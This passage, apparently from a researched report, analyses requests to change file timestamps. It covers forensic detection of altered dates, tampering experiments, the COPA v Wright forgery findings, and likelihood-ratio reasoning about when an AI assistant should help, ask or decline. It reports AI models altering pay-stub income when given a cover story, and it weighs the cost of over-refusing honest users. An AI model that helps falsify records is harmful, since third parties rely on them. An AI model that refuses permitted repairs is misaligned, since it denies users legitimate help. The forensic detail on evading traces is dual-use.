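CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with one Deloitte partner records that she was the lead partner on about 80 audits during the period and backdated working papers in an unknown number of them to cope with her workload. She had understood the firm's 2016 warning to be about hiding work done after an audit report. By her account, she had reviewed everything before the firm gave its opinions, and she changed the dates, without malice, to show more accurately when she had done so. She accepted that her motive was irrelevant to whether she had broken the rules and did not mitigate the breach. Canadian Accountant's *CPA Ontario fines Deloitte Canada partners over backdating of audit working papers* (2024) reports that five current and former partners each had to pay $20,000 in fines and $20,000 in costs.

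A regulator can set motive aside because its rule is about the accuracy of the file. Motive matters more to someone trying to tell repair from fabrication. But even if everything she said was true and every date she entered was the day she finished her review, the edits weren't repairs, because a sign-off date records the signing and her belief was about the review.

Whether she fabricated the dates depends on what she thought the date field meant. If she thought it meant the date of the review, she entered what she believed was the correct date and simply misunderstood the field. Her mistake would then be more like that of the photographer who adds six hours when he should subtract them. If she knew readers would take it as the day she signed, she gave them a date she knew was false and expected them to rely on it. Her good reason for choosing that date doesn't change this.

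It is harder to believe that someone innocently misunderstood the date field when the software has been redesigned to stop people from editing it. Someone who has to turn back a computer's clock to enter a date has good reason to suspect that she isn't supposed to choose it. Auditors at Deloitte would have had less reason for suspicion than auditors at a firm with clear instructions, but they knew they were bypassing a control.

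The person dating the record must also sincerely believe that the particular date is correct. An auditor may be certain that she finished before the report came out on 15 March but not know whether she finished on the 6th or the 12th. Her evidence supports "before 15 March", which she can write in a note but can't enter in a date field.

When the field records the earlier event, the same belief can support a correction. The manager typing her minutes in June may have a form with separate fields for the meeting date and the writing date, both of which the software has filled with 9 June. If her diary shows that the meeting was on 12 May, changing the meeting date to 12 May is a correction, but changing the writing date to 12 May would make that field false, however well she remembers the meeting.

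## Which date fields the request names

The manager typing up her minutes in June had two date fields on her form and a good reason to change only one. Most files have more than two, and people differ in which ones they mention. The Florida photographer mentioned only the capture time, while the user with the contract named the signing, created and modified dates and wanted all three changed to 28 March.

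Those choices mostly show who the new dates are for.

### The main date fields

| Where it is stored | Date field | What it records | Who mostly uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Capture time | When someone took the picture | Families, whose albums sort by it |
| Photograph | Digitised time | When the picture became a digital file | People cataloguing scanned prints |
| Photograph | Modified time | When the image file last changed | People who edit photographs |
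| File system | Created | When the file appeared on that disk | People sorting a folder |
| File system | Modified | When the contents last changed | Backup programs, people looking for the latest version |
| File system | Accessed | When someone or something last read the file | Administrators clearing out old files |
| Office document or PDF | Created | When someone started the document | Anyone asking when it was made |
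| Office document or PDF | Modified | When someone last saved it | Colleagues comparing versions |
| Git | Author date | When someone wrote a change | Readers of a project's history |
| Git | Committer date | When someone added the change to the history in its present form | People maintaining the project |
| System or audit log | Entry time | When the computer recorded an event | Administrators, auditors, investigators |

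Several date fields have the same name. If a lawyer emails a Word document to a client, the client's computer gives the file a new created date, but the created date inside the document stays the same. Someone who asks to change "the creation date" could mean either. Forensic examiners use both kinds. Han and Lee's *A Study on the Processing of Timestamps* notes this for video and other media files on phones.

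Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, mostly source code. Suppose a volunteer writes a correction on Monday and emails it to the project's maintainer, who adds it on Thursday. Git records Monday as the author date and Thursday as the committer date. If the maintainer later rearranges the history, the committer date normally changes again, but the author date doesn't.

Logs are different because users aren't meant to edit them. The built-in Windows event log viewer lets people read the entries or clear them all, but not rewrite one. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, use this example in a list of seven factors that affect how well a record resists tampering. Another factor is whether ordinary users can see the record at all, which matters for requests too. Any photo app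 displays the capture time, so a request to change it needs no special knowledge, but few people come across an audit log unless their work involves one or they are worried about what is in it.

### What people want each field for

A wrong capture time puts a holiday picture in the wrong place in the album, and the usual fix is to change it. A request that names the capture time is therefore consistent with an honest correction. It is also consistent with deception by a man who wants a photograph of his undamaged car to appear to predate an accident, since an insurer may look at the same field. An honest person may never mention the capture time. Someone whose folder window shows only a "date modified" column might ask to change that date, find the album still out of order, and make a second request that looks like an attempt to cover more fields.

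A document's created date matters less in everyday life, because most people look for the latest version of a report, not the day somebody started it. It becomes important when people dispute who wrote something first or whether a policy existed before an accident, and those disputes give people a reason to lie. But copying a file can also make the created date wrong. If a manager starts every contract by copying the previous one, the created date inside each new contract may be the day somebody began the first, years ago. She might ask to change it to the real date, which would be later.

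People likewise change Git's dates for both deceptive and legitimate reasons. A student might want an earlier author date on late coursework. A developer moving a project into Git from an older system needs to supply thousands of old dates, or the whole history will appear to have been written on the day of the move. Git calculates each change's identifier partly from its dates, so altering an old date changes that identifier and every later one. Anyone with an earlier copy of the project can then see that somebody has rewritten the history.

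Some people ask for every field to have the same date. This is the purpose of normalisation, but in a repair it is usually a mistake because the correct dates are different. Suppose the parties really had signed the contract on 28 March, and their lawyer had started the document on 14 March and last saved it on 27 March. A full repair would restore those three dates, while setting them all to 28 March would make two of them wrong. A fabricator may want all three to match because a reader who finds 9 April in one of them could start asking questions.

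Honest people also ask for matching dates, often because they don't know what the fields mean. Someone who thinks a file has only one date, and keeps seeing the wrong one in different places, will say "change all of them". ExifTool also has a single option that changes a photograph's capture, digitised and modified times together, and someone who uses it to correct for a wrong camera clock may not have thought about the digitised and modified times. An assistant therefore learns more about intent when the requester listed the fields than when a tool's default included them.

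How strongly a request for every date field to agree suggests fabrication depends on the users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of every 100 fabrication requests ask for this and 10 of every 100 other requests do. The likelihood ratio is then 3. At an archive that puts its release date on everything, 60 of every 100 other requests might ask for it, which would lower the ratio to 0.5 and make the request mild evidence against fabrication.

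### Requests to hide the edit

Suppose the log of a company's photo library accurately records that on 7 October somebody changed a picture's capture time from 15:10 to 08:10. A person fabricating the time would be better off without that entry. A person repairing it has no reason to remove the entry and may be glad of it later, because it preserves the old value and lets a colleague check the seven-hour correction.

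The strongest sign of fabrication in the choice of fields is therefore a request to alter an independent log or to hide that a date has changed. Changing the log entry in this example would replace a true date with a false one, whatever the truth about the photograph.

Some forgers do worry about such traces. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction*, the study in which students mostly used constant offsets, distinguishes inconsistencies in the altered data from traces of the tools used to alter it, and reports clear signs that the students considered both. In the Moscow laboratory, somebody removed entries from the logs of users' commands. But these people expected an investigation. Someone who wants an earlier date on an invoice may never have heard of a log, so most fabrication requests could lack this feature.

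If 5 in 100 fabrication requests and 1 in 1,000 others ask to hide the edit (the made-up figures used earlier for a rare feature, a ratio of 50), asking would raise the probability of fabrication from 10% to 85%. Not asking would lower it only to 9.6%.

The high ratio depends on how the assistant defines hiding an edit. A photographer correcting capture times may ask to leave the file system's modified date alone because she sorts her folders by it or doesn't want her backup program to copy 400 pictures again. Taken literally, she is asking for an edit that doesn't show in the field meant to record edits. Many photo programs offer an ordinary setting for this. If the assistant counted her request as hiding an edit, and 2 of every 100 honest requests were like it, the ratio would drop from 50 to 2.5.

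Other innocent people do want a history removed. A charity publishing a report may want to strip out the authors' names, comments and editing dates for privacy. A teacher may need altered files for a forensics class. An administrator whose server clock was three hours wrong may ask to shift the times in a log, although a note giving the error would usually be better because it leaves the original entries intact. In all three cases the requester can say who will know about the change. The charity's staff still have the original, and the teacher knows which files are altered. It is harder to think of an honest reason for hiding the edit from the person who will rely on the date.

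### How examiners look for altered dates in Windows

Windows normally stores files using a file system called NTFS, which keeps two sets of created, modified, accessed and record-changed dates for every file. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020) explain in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability* that programs can change the first set. Windows keeps the second set with the file's name, and programs can't write to it directly. If somebody changes the first set, the two may no longer match.

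Suppose a student finishes a report on 3 March and has its modified date changed to 1 March. The second set of dates may still contain 3 March, which suggests that somebody altered the first set. But the same mismatch can occur if another student finishes her report on 1 March, emails it to herself in a compressed folder and unpacks it on 3 March, because unpacking often restores the old modified date.

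Some programs for altering dates leave another sign. NTFS stores times to a tiny fraction of a second, and one program that Palmbach and Breitinger tested fills the last seven digits with zeros. By chance, that would happen to one timestamp in ten million, and Palmbach and Breitinger call it extremely unlikely. But common compressed folders store times only to the nearest two seconds, so files unpacked from them can have the same zeros, which therefore prove very little on a computer full of unpacked files.

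Earlier researchers had written rules for what normal dates look like. For example, a file's created date should not be later than its last access. Palmbach and Breitinger accepted a 2016 study's finding that these rules can't catch a forger who follows them, so they looked for evidence elsewhere on the computer. They made four text files on the afternoon of 1 March 2019 and altered the dates of three the next day, using a different program for each. All three then had a created date of 18:31:58 on 1 March, about four hours after the real one.

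| Other trace on the computer | What it showed | Why it conflicted with the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that Windows makes when someone opens a file | Windows made them at about 14:17 on 1 March | A shortcut can't be older than the file it leads to |
| Login records | Nobody was logged in from 14:52 on 1 March to 14:37 on 2 March | The files seemed to have been created while nobody was there |
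| Journal of changes to files | The three files' details changed at about 15:00 on 2 March | The files' own dates put their last change on 1 March |
| Records of programs starting | Each date-changing program ran within a second of a change | They linked the change to a program |

A fifth trace, the log that Windows uses to recover from a crash, contained the old and new dates of only one of the three files. In normal use, newer entries in this log replace the old ones after two or three hours.

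These comparisons can also produce false alarms. An antivirus scan run by Palmbach and Breitinger changed the accessed dates of all the test files, which could look like tampering to someone comparing them with the shortcuts. One rule they propose is that a file's created and modified dates must fall within a time when a user was logged in. A report copied from a colleague's laptop could break that rule, since it may keep a modified date from an evening when the computer being examined was switched off. Heinzl and Nissl say that examiners must rule out clock errors, mix-ups between files and ordinary operations that preserve dates before they treat a mismatch as evidence of manipulation.

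Palmbach and Breitinger also tried to remove the evidence and concluded that none of the five traces could withstand a determined user. But removing one trace sometimes created another. Clearing the event log, for example, added a new entry with the time and the user's name. Their test involved only four files, so it shows what kinds of conflict can occur but not how often examiners find them.

Software now makes many of these comparisons automatically. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* (Oh, Lee and Hwang, 2024) describes the methods behind a newer version of one such program, NTFS Log Tracker. *Analysis of Timestamp Manipulation Detection Tools* (dos Santos, 2024) compares that version with its predecessor and another program, TimestampAnalyser. Both older programs missed alterations, and TimestampAnalyser also produced many false alarms. The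 newer version did better, but only one of the 19 test cases was a deliberate alteration. The others were ordinary actions such as renaming a file or saving a Word document, which dos Santos included because a new version of Windows can change how these actions affect a file's dates. After such a change, a detection rule that used to work may start to flag files whose dates nobody has tampered with.

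Luh and Galhuber report in *Timestamp Patterns in Windows Forensics* that different applications leave distinct combinations of dates on the files they handle, and that examiners can detect the use of forgery tools. SANS Institute's *Breaking Time* (2025) examined the evidence that altered dates leave on three file systems found on Linux computers and memory cards. These findings don't help much with a single emailed document, because most of the traces stay on the sender's computer.

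### Forgers and examiners in the same class

Freiling and Hösch (2018), in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, asked graduate students in a digital forensics course to forge evidence and then try to detect each other's forgeries. Each student received a copy of a computer's disk and had to make it look as though someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it in the past. The researchers mixed the forged copies with original disks on which someone really had done this. Each student then examined a randomly chosen disk, knowing that the chance of a forgery was 50%. In a second round, the forgers had to write a program to make the changes instead of working on the disk themselves.

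In the first round, the students recognised all six forgeries they examined and four of the five originals. In the second, they judged all six disks correctly. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) give these counts in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, where they review the work before reporting their own.

The one false alarm came from a student who spent longer on the disk than almost anyone else. According to *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* (Hosch, 2018), a talk about the experiment, the student found log entries showing that the computer had stopped synchronising its clock and took them as proof of forgery. The researchers never learned what caused the entries, but it was not tampering. Hosch concluded that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain.

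Examiners took an average of 386 minutes to correctly identify an original and 680 to correctly identify a forgery. Examining a forged disk consistently took less time than forging it. Examiners caught all six forgeries, but the sample is too small to rule out a high miss rate. If they missed 39% of forgeries on average, they would still catch six in a row about one time in 20.

Larger experiments found more mistakes. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, used copies of a computer's working memory instead of its disk and had students forge traces of a connection to another machine. In the 2022 experiments, students worked with disks again and were asked to remove evidence of a website visit.

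| Experiment | Examiners | Forgeries recognised | Originals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit added to disk, 2018, first round | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Connection added to memory, 2020 | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Connection added to memory, 2020 | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Visit removed from disk, 2022, first attempt | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Visit removed from disk, 2022, second attempt | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
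| Visit removed from disk, 2022 | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

The two groups of professionals worked in teams at forensics conferences. In the memory experiment, they judged 82% of forgeries and 9% of originals to be forged, so a verdict of "forged" had a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. If one item in ten is a forgery, that verdict raises the probability of forgery to about 51%. In the disk experiment, they judged 63% of forgeries and 36% of originals to be forged, a ratio of about 1.7, so the same verdict would raise the probability only to 16%.

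The tasks were also different, so the difference doesn't show that disks are harder to judge than memory. Schneider and colleagues also had trouble running the 2022 experiments and warn that it is hard to describe such a task clearly to participants. In interviews, the two best teams disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible.

Vanini and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that examiners are likely to detect tampering, especially with file metadata, the information stored about a file. That may be right when examiners have the whole computer and a reason to suspect somebody. All the participants in those experiments knew that many of their items were forged. An employer who receives one backdated PDF doesn't have the computer or that warning, so everyday forgeries are probably detected far less often than the forgeries in the experiments were.

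### *COPA v Wright*

The forger in *COPA v Wright* faced experts who could compare many date fields. Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, and relied on documents that seemed to show him working on it before its release. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) sued him in England to have the claim rejected. The High Court announced on 14 March 2024 that he was not Satoshi, and gave its reasons in May.

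*Developments in the expert evidence*, a part of the main judgment, records that the two forgery experts, one for each side, reviewed 47 of Wright's documents together. They agreed that 32 contained manipulated dates or were unreliable for other reasons. In an appendix, *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (High Court, 2024), the judge upheld every allegation of forgery and found Wright responsible for each one.

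Wright forged one document during the trial itself, an email apparently sent to his former solicitor on 2 December 2019, to support his account of some bookkeeping records. The company logo in the email contained an encoded timestamp of 18 February 2024, and the technical header had a timestamp in a format that nobody had used before early 2022. The solicitor's old firm had received a version of the email, visibly dated 2019, on 18 February 2024. The judge found that Wright had written it that day with his computer's clock set back.

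Wright replied that an unknown enemy must have sent the firm a fake copy to discredit him, perhaps after bugging his house. He suggested that the logo's timestamp came from somebody using the email program Outlook. Software can put a new date on old material, but COPA's expert rejected this explanation, which would not have accounted for the header or the message in the firm's records. The judge called Wright's story absurd.

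The bookkeeping records had a similar problem. Wright offered a database to replace earlier, discredited records. It included a purchase dated August 2008, but its log listed the entries in the order they were added, which revealed backdating. The experts on both sides agreed that the records were forged in May or June 2023. Wright blamed updates to the accounting software. An update might explain why old entries showed signs of a recent version, but not the order of the log.

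After COPA's expert had served his first report, Wright produced more documents, nearly all in formats that store few or no dates inside the file. COPA asked the judge to infer that he had chosen these formats because they gave an examiner less information. The judge found that the new documents COPA had challenged were forgeries too. Plain text is normal for programmers and scientists, so choosing such a format is not suspicious by itself, but Wright's original disclosure had contained no documents of this kind.

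The case is good evidence that conflicts between date fields can expose a forgery, but it can't show how often they do. Two teams of experts had months to study the documents, and the judge considered most of the forgeries "clumsy", according to Simkins' *All wrong for Wright*, a law firm's summary. The figure of 32 documents out of 47 isn't a detection rate, because nobody can count the forgeries that both experts might have missed.

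## How much the features prove together

The contract request covers one file and would move its dates earlier, to a day just before a bonus cutoff. Each of these three features is weak evidence of fabrication by itself. Whether all three together should convince an assistant depends on how common fabrication is and how often they appear together in honest requests.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

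The rule for combining evidence is easiest to use with odds. If one request in 200 is fabrication, there are 199 other requests for each fabrication, so the odds are 1 to 199 before anyone looks at the features. These are the *prior odds*. The odds afterwards, the *posterior odds*, are

posterior odds = prior odds × P(all the features | fabrication) / P(all the features | not fabrication)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio for the whole set of features. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the same rule for trials. There, a forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, whereas an assistant has to supply both.

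Here is an example with invented figures:

| Feature | Share of fabrication requests | Share of other requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Date moves earlier | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| New date is just before a deadline | 50% | 5% | 10 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 60. The posterior odds are then 60 to 199, which is a probability of 60 / 259, or about 23%.

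The same calculation can be done with counts. Among 20,000 requests, there are 100 fabrications and 19,900 others. Multiplying the shares in each column gives 36 fabrications and about 119 other requests with all three features. These roughly 155 requests would seem equally suspicious to the assistant, but more than three quarters of them would not be fabrications.

### Features that come as a package

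The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, a condition that *A defense of Columbo* (2010) includes in its introduction to this kind of reasoning. For two medical tests to be independent, according to Newman and Kohn's *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (2018), knowing one result must not help a doctor predict the other, either among people who have the disease or among people who don't.

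For timestamps, the two groups are fabrication requests and all other requests. Within each group, knowing that a request covers one file must not help predict whether the new date falls just before a deadline.

The three features are unlikely to be independent among honest people. Many of those who ask for a date that falls just before a deadline are like the student who finished an essay on time and lost its original date by downloading it again. They have one file to fix and its date is too late, so a single accident has produced all three features.

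Suppose 4% of the other requests have all three features, instead of the 0.6% that multiplication predicts, and 48% of fabrication requests do, instead of 36%. The joint ratio is 0.48 / 0.04 = 12. The posterior odds are 12 to 199, a probability of about 6%. Of the 20,000 requests, 844 now have all three features, and only 48 of those are fabrication requests.

An office where dates decide bonuses might have a higher base rate, say one request in 20. The prior odds are then 1 to 19, and the answers change again:

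| Base rate | Features independent (ratio 60) | Features come as a package (ratio 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 23% | 6% |
| 1 in 20 | 76% | 39% |

All four percentages are for a request with the same three features.

Newman and Kohn show the same error in real medical data. Two signs of Down syndrome on a 13-week ultrasound are extra fluid at the back of the neck and a nasal bone that doesn't show. In a study of 5,556 fetuses, the likelihood ratios for these signs were 7 and 27.8, which multiply to about 194, but the measured ratio for both signs together was 68.8. About 6% of the fetuses had Down syndrome, so multiplying would put the probability for a fetus with both signs at 92.5%, when the correct figure was 81%. Even among healthy fetuses, the nasal bone didn't show in 7.5% of those with the extra fluid, compared with 2.0% of those without it, probably because some develop slowly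 and have both signs for a while.

Newman and Kohn give several reasons why tests overlap, and all of them apply to timestamp requests. Two tests may partly measure the same thing. The features "earlier" and "just before a deadline" do, because hardly anyone needs a later date to meet a deadline. People with the same disease can differ, and so can fabricators, because someone forging a contract will ask for different things than someone forging a year of inspections. Healthy people vary, and so do honest requests, which include both repairs and normalisation.

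Overlap doesn't always weaken the evidence. If the features appeared as a set in fabrications but independently in other requests, the joint ratio in the example would be 0.48 / 0.006 = 80, higher than the product. An assistant therefore can't correct for overlap by reducing the product by a standard amount.

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Collins* (1968) is a well-known legal warning about multiplying probabilities. Somebody had pushed a woman over in a Los Angeles alley and stolen her purse. A witness described a white woman with a blonde ponytail getting into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. At the trial of a couple who fitted this description, the prosecutor had a mathematics instructor assume probabilities for six characteristics, such as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. Their product was 1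 in 12 million.

The court reversed the husband's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent, and some men obviously have both a beard and a moustache. The court calculated that, even on the prosecutor's own figures, there was a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple fitted the description. The ratios of 3, 2 and 10 in the timestamp example also have no evidence behind them.

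### How strong the evidence would have to be

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the rule in reverse to calculate the likelihood ratio a tool needs. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the ratio must be at least as large as the prior odds against. The minimum is 19 when the base rate is 1 in 20, and 199 when it is 1 in 200. The joint ratio of 12 is too low in both cases.

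Pollanen wrote about tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent crime, so the tools would need ratios of 19 to 49 to be right half the time. Their actual ratios seem to be about 2 to 6. Adjusting the scores to give more realistic probabilities doesn't help, because it doesn't make the tools better at telling the two groups apart.

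How often a tool's flags are right depends heavily on the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) imagines a detector that recognises 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If one essay in 100 is AI-written, only about 16% of the detector's flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well AI models check citations, adds that the base rate doesn't affect which tool is better. When 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags were right, but the tools would have ranked the same at any other rate. Similarly, a ranking of the features of timestamp requests would stay the same if the share of fabrication changed, but it might not if the mix of innocent requests changed, because that alters the ratios.

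Some honest people will also trigger more false alarms than others. Pollanen notes that people in heavily policed areas collect more recorded "risk factors" even if they are no more likely to offend. In a made-up example where 3% of people in each of two groups offend, the same flag is right 64% of the time for the less policed group and 11% for the more policed one. Deadlines could have a similar effect. An accountant who closes a client's books every month will make many honest requests that involve a single document and a date just before a deadline. An assistant that flagged those features would wrongly flag her far more often than a hobby photographer.

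### Four requests compared

Here are four requests as an assistant might receive them:

- "The times on all 400 pictures from my Denver trip are seven hours fast. Please set them back."
- "Please give this scanned photo a capture date of June 1974."
- "Please change the date on this invoice from 2 July to 29 June." The client's budget closes on 30 June, and the assistant knows this.
- "Here are 26 fire-door inspection forms. Please date one for each Monday from 6 April to 28 September 2026."

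An assistant could score the features together by multiplying the invented ratios from the earlier table. When a feature is absent, the assistant would use the ratio for its absence. For example, 10% of fabrication requests and 70% of the others cover several files, so the ratio for "several files" is about 0.14.

| Request | Score | What carries the weight | Stated fact that would reverse the reading |
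|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 0.15 | The seven hours match the time difference, and the change covers the whole trip | The camera had already switched to Denver time |
| Scanned print | 3.2 | The request names the capture time, which scanning often gets wrong | A buyer wants a picture from 1974, and the seller has no idea when it was taken |
| Invoice | 60 | The new date is one day before the budget closes | She emailed the invoice on 29 June, and her template later replaced the date |
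| Fire-door forms | 0.15 | The request supplies 26 dates from a calendar, with no sign of when anyone inspected the doors | She is copying the dates from a logbook that the inspector filled in each week |

The invoice gets the highest score, which seems reasonable. But the score doesn't distinguish the fire-door forms from the holiday photographs, since both requests cover many files, move dates into the past and have no deadline nearby. It also makes the family scan look about 20 times more suspicious than the forms.

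The forms are worrying because of how the dates were chosen. Each one records an inspection of the doors on a particular day, and nothing in the request suggests that the person asking knows when, or whether, it happened. Real inspections follow a schedule, so an even weekly pattern doesn't prove that the dates were invented, but over six months an inspector will usually miss a week or come on a Tuesday. Four of these Mondays were public holidays in England, including 6 April, which was Easter Monday. If the building was closed on those days, the dates are almost certainly invented. Even if there is a logbook to copy from, the new forms should be marked as typed up later.

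The innocent explanation for the invoice is easy to check. Some templates insert today's date every time someone opens the document, so an invoice from June can show a July date without anyone typing it. The email shows that the invoice existed by 29 June, when the client received a copy, even if the template later changed the date. Without the email, the request is still open to doubt, and nobody has the figures needed to tell whether that doubt is 6% or 76%.

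The request about the scanned print covers one file and moves its date back by more than 50 years, but both are normal for a scan of an old print. If the requester leaves the digitised time at 2026, the file also shows that somebody scanned an older picture. The seller's request would put the same date in the same field, but it would be fabrication because the seller has no reason to believe the date and wants the buyer to rely on it.

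The fact that reverses the reading of the holiday photographs doesn't prove quite as much. If the camera had already switched to Denver time, moving the timestamps back would make 400 correct times wrong. The photographer might be deceiving somebody, or might not know that the camera had updated itself.

### Requesters who know what looks suspicious

The assistant usually learns these facts from the requester, who can leave them out or make them up. The seller needn't mention the buyer, and someone inventing fire-door inspections can claim to have a logbook. In *Collins*, the court remarked that the driver of the yellow car might have been wearing a false beard. Features that people can fake or hide are weaker evidence once those people know somebody is looking for them.

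In the earlier made-up example, 5 in 100 fabricators asked to hide an edit, and the likelihood ratio was 50. If four out of five of those fabricators learn to leave the request out, the ratio falls to 10, and the feature misses 99 in 100 fabrications, up from 95.

A request that leaves out its purpose may well succeed. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, found that 15 models tried to raise the income on a test pay stub in 14.1% of trials when the request mentioned a loan, 33.1% when it gave no reason and 66.2% when it blamed a printing error. The three wordings also differed in other ways, and some of the team have ties to forgery-detection companies.

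Some features are harder to leave out of a request because the deception needs them. Someone who wants a bonus for the first quarter can avoid mentioning the bonus, but still has to ask for a date in the first quarter. Someone deceiving an insurer has to change a date that the insurer will see. But honest requests often have these features too, so they are weak evidence of deception on their own.

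An assistant that looks for suspicious features will mostly catch people who are candid or careless. The candid ones may include business people who see nothing wrong with backdating a document, and auditors who think they are putting the right date on their work. An honest person who mentions a deadline will also look worse than a forger who doesn't. If users learn that openness gets them refused, honest people will start leaving out their reasons too, and the assistant will have even less to judge by.

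### The missing dataset

There appears to be no published collection of real requests to change dates that includes each requester's verified intent. Without one, nobody can say how often someone relying on these features would wrongly suspect an honest person or miss a fabrication.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to testing whether a request reveals its purpose. Its dataset, built to train safety software, has 1,724 descriptions of what users intended, covering 1,275 difficult prompts. But annotators inferred those intentions from the prompts alone, so the descriptions can't show whether a prompt reveals what its user actually intended. When two annotators judged whether the same prompt was harmful, they agreed only moderately (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

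Other researchers know the purpose of each request because they invented it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 805 generated prompts in 115 sets, and within each set the task stays the same while the apparent intention changes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same question with a harmless scenario and a malicious one. Both are useful for testing how models respond, but neither can show how often real people have each purpose or how real fabricators word their requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, excludes any case that involves altering dates and classes all such cases as forgery, whatever the reason.

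WildChat is a public collection of real conversations from people who got free access to AI models in return for sharing their chats. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the version with 4.8 million conversations includes the full text, the user's country and state, and a scrambled form of the internet address that can help link chats by the same person. A researcher could search it for requests to change dates and count their features. But WildChat doesn't record why anyone asked, and people planning a forgery may be less willing to share their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used an AI model to label WildChat conversations, warns that labels for intent "still involve interpretation" and that the collection doesn't represent all users.

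To measure an error rate, a study would collect every request to change a date that an assistant received from consenting users over some period. Choosing only the odd-looking requests would distort the base rate. One group of researchers would record the features of each request without knowing its purpose. Another would establish the purpose without seeing the wording, so that a suspicious phrase couldn't influence the label.

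A university would be a good place to try this, because its servers may keep dated copies of students' drafts. If a student asks to change an essay's date to 10 May, the researchers could check whether the finished essay existed then. The server copies can show that the new date is false, but not whether the student knew, so the researchers would also need to interview students confidentially and promise not to punish them for anything they say. Some cases would stay unresolved, and even a few could make the base rate of fabrication much less certain. If the researchers found 100 fabrications among 20,000 requests but couldn't classify another 200, the rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

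The study would also have to be large. Recording each of the four features as present or absent gives 16 combinations, so 100 fabrications would average only about six per combination. Newman and Kohn describe measuring the likelihood ratio for each combination as one way to handle several tests, but warn that even large samples may contain too few cases of the rarer combinations. Researchers could add fabrications from disciplinary cases, since a likelihood ratio compares rates within two groups, which don't have to be in their natural proportions. But those cases would come from people who got caught, so they may over-represent careless fabricators.

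The researchers would then need to test the ratios on new requests and repeat the study a year or two after publishing it. By then some fabricators would have learned from it which features look suspicious, and any fall in the ratios would give a first estimate of how much they had adapted.

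## What an AI assistant should do with an uncertain reading

The invoice request has a 6% chance of being fabrication under one set of assumptions and 76% under another, and an assistant has to reply without knowing which set is right. It could mistakenly refuse someone who is restoring a true date, or mistakenly help someone falsify a record that other people will rely on.

These mistakes harm different people. If the assistant refuses the Florida photographer, he has to find another program or put up with an album in the wrong order, but he knows about the refusal and can complain. If the assistant puts false dates on 26 fire-door forms, the risk falls on the people in the building, who never see the conversation and may never learn that nobody inspected the doors. Refusals aren't always trivial, though. The woman who really did email her invoice on 29 June may wait months for her money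 if it goes into the wrong budget year.

### What each reply costs

Suppose that 6 of 100 invoice requests like hers involve fabrication, and that helping one fabricator does 10 times as much harm as refusing one honest person.

- If the assistant helps everyone, the cost is 6 × 10 = 60.
- If it declines every request, the cost is 94 × 1 = 94.
- If it first asks how the requester knows the right date, the cost depends on the answers. Say that answering costs each honest person 0.05, that 2% of honest people can't answer and the assistant refuses them, and that 60% of fabricators invent a good enough answer. The total is 94 × 0.05 + 94 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.6 × 10, or about 43.

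Asking leads to a smaller loss than helping or declining. But if 76 of the 100 requests involved fabrication, the losses would be 760 for helping, 24 for declining and about 458 for asking, so the assistant should decline.

Changing the harm has the same kind of effect, even if the probability stays at 6%. If a fabrication does only as much harm as a wrongful refusal, helping everyone costs 6 and asking costs about 10. If it does 100 times as much, declining costs 94 and asking costs about 367. The same arithmetic gives the probabilities at which the cheapest reply changes:

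| Harm from one fabrication, compared with one wrongful refusal | Ask if the chance of fabrication is above | Decline if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 61% |
| 10 times as much | 1.7% | 13% |
| 100 times as much | 0.2% | 1.5% |

An assistant that thinks there is a 10% chance of fabrication should therefore change the dates in a holiday album without comment, ask about an invoice and decline to date a safety record. These figures are invented, and it is hard to compare the harm of an untidy album with that of a fire. But an assistant that uses the same cut-off for every request is in effect treating the two as equally harmful.

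### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave. Under these guidelines, when a request is ambiguous and only some of the reasonable interpretations are acceptable, the model should assume the best and not judge the user. OpenAI accepts that some people will take advantage of this, but regards that as misuse by a person, which it can deal with by acting against the account.

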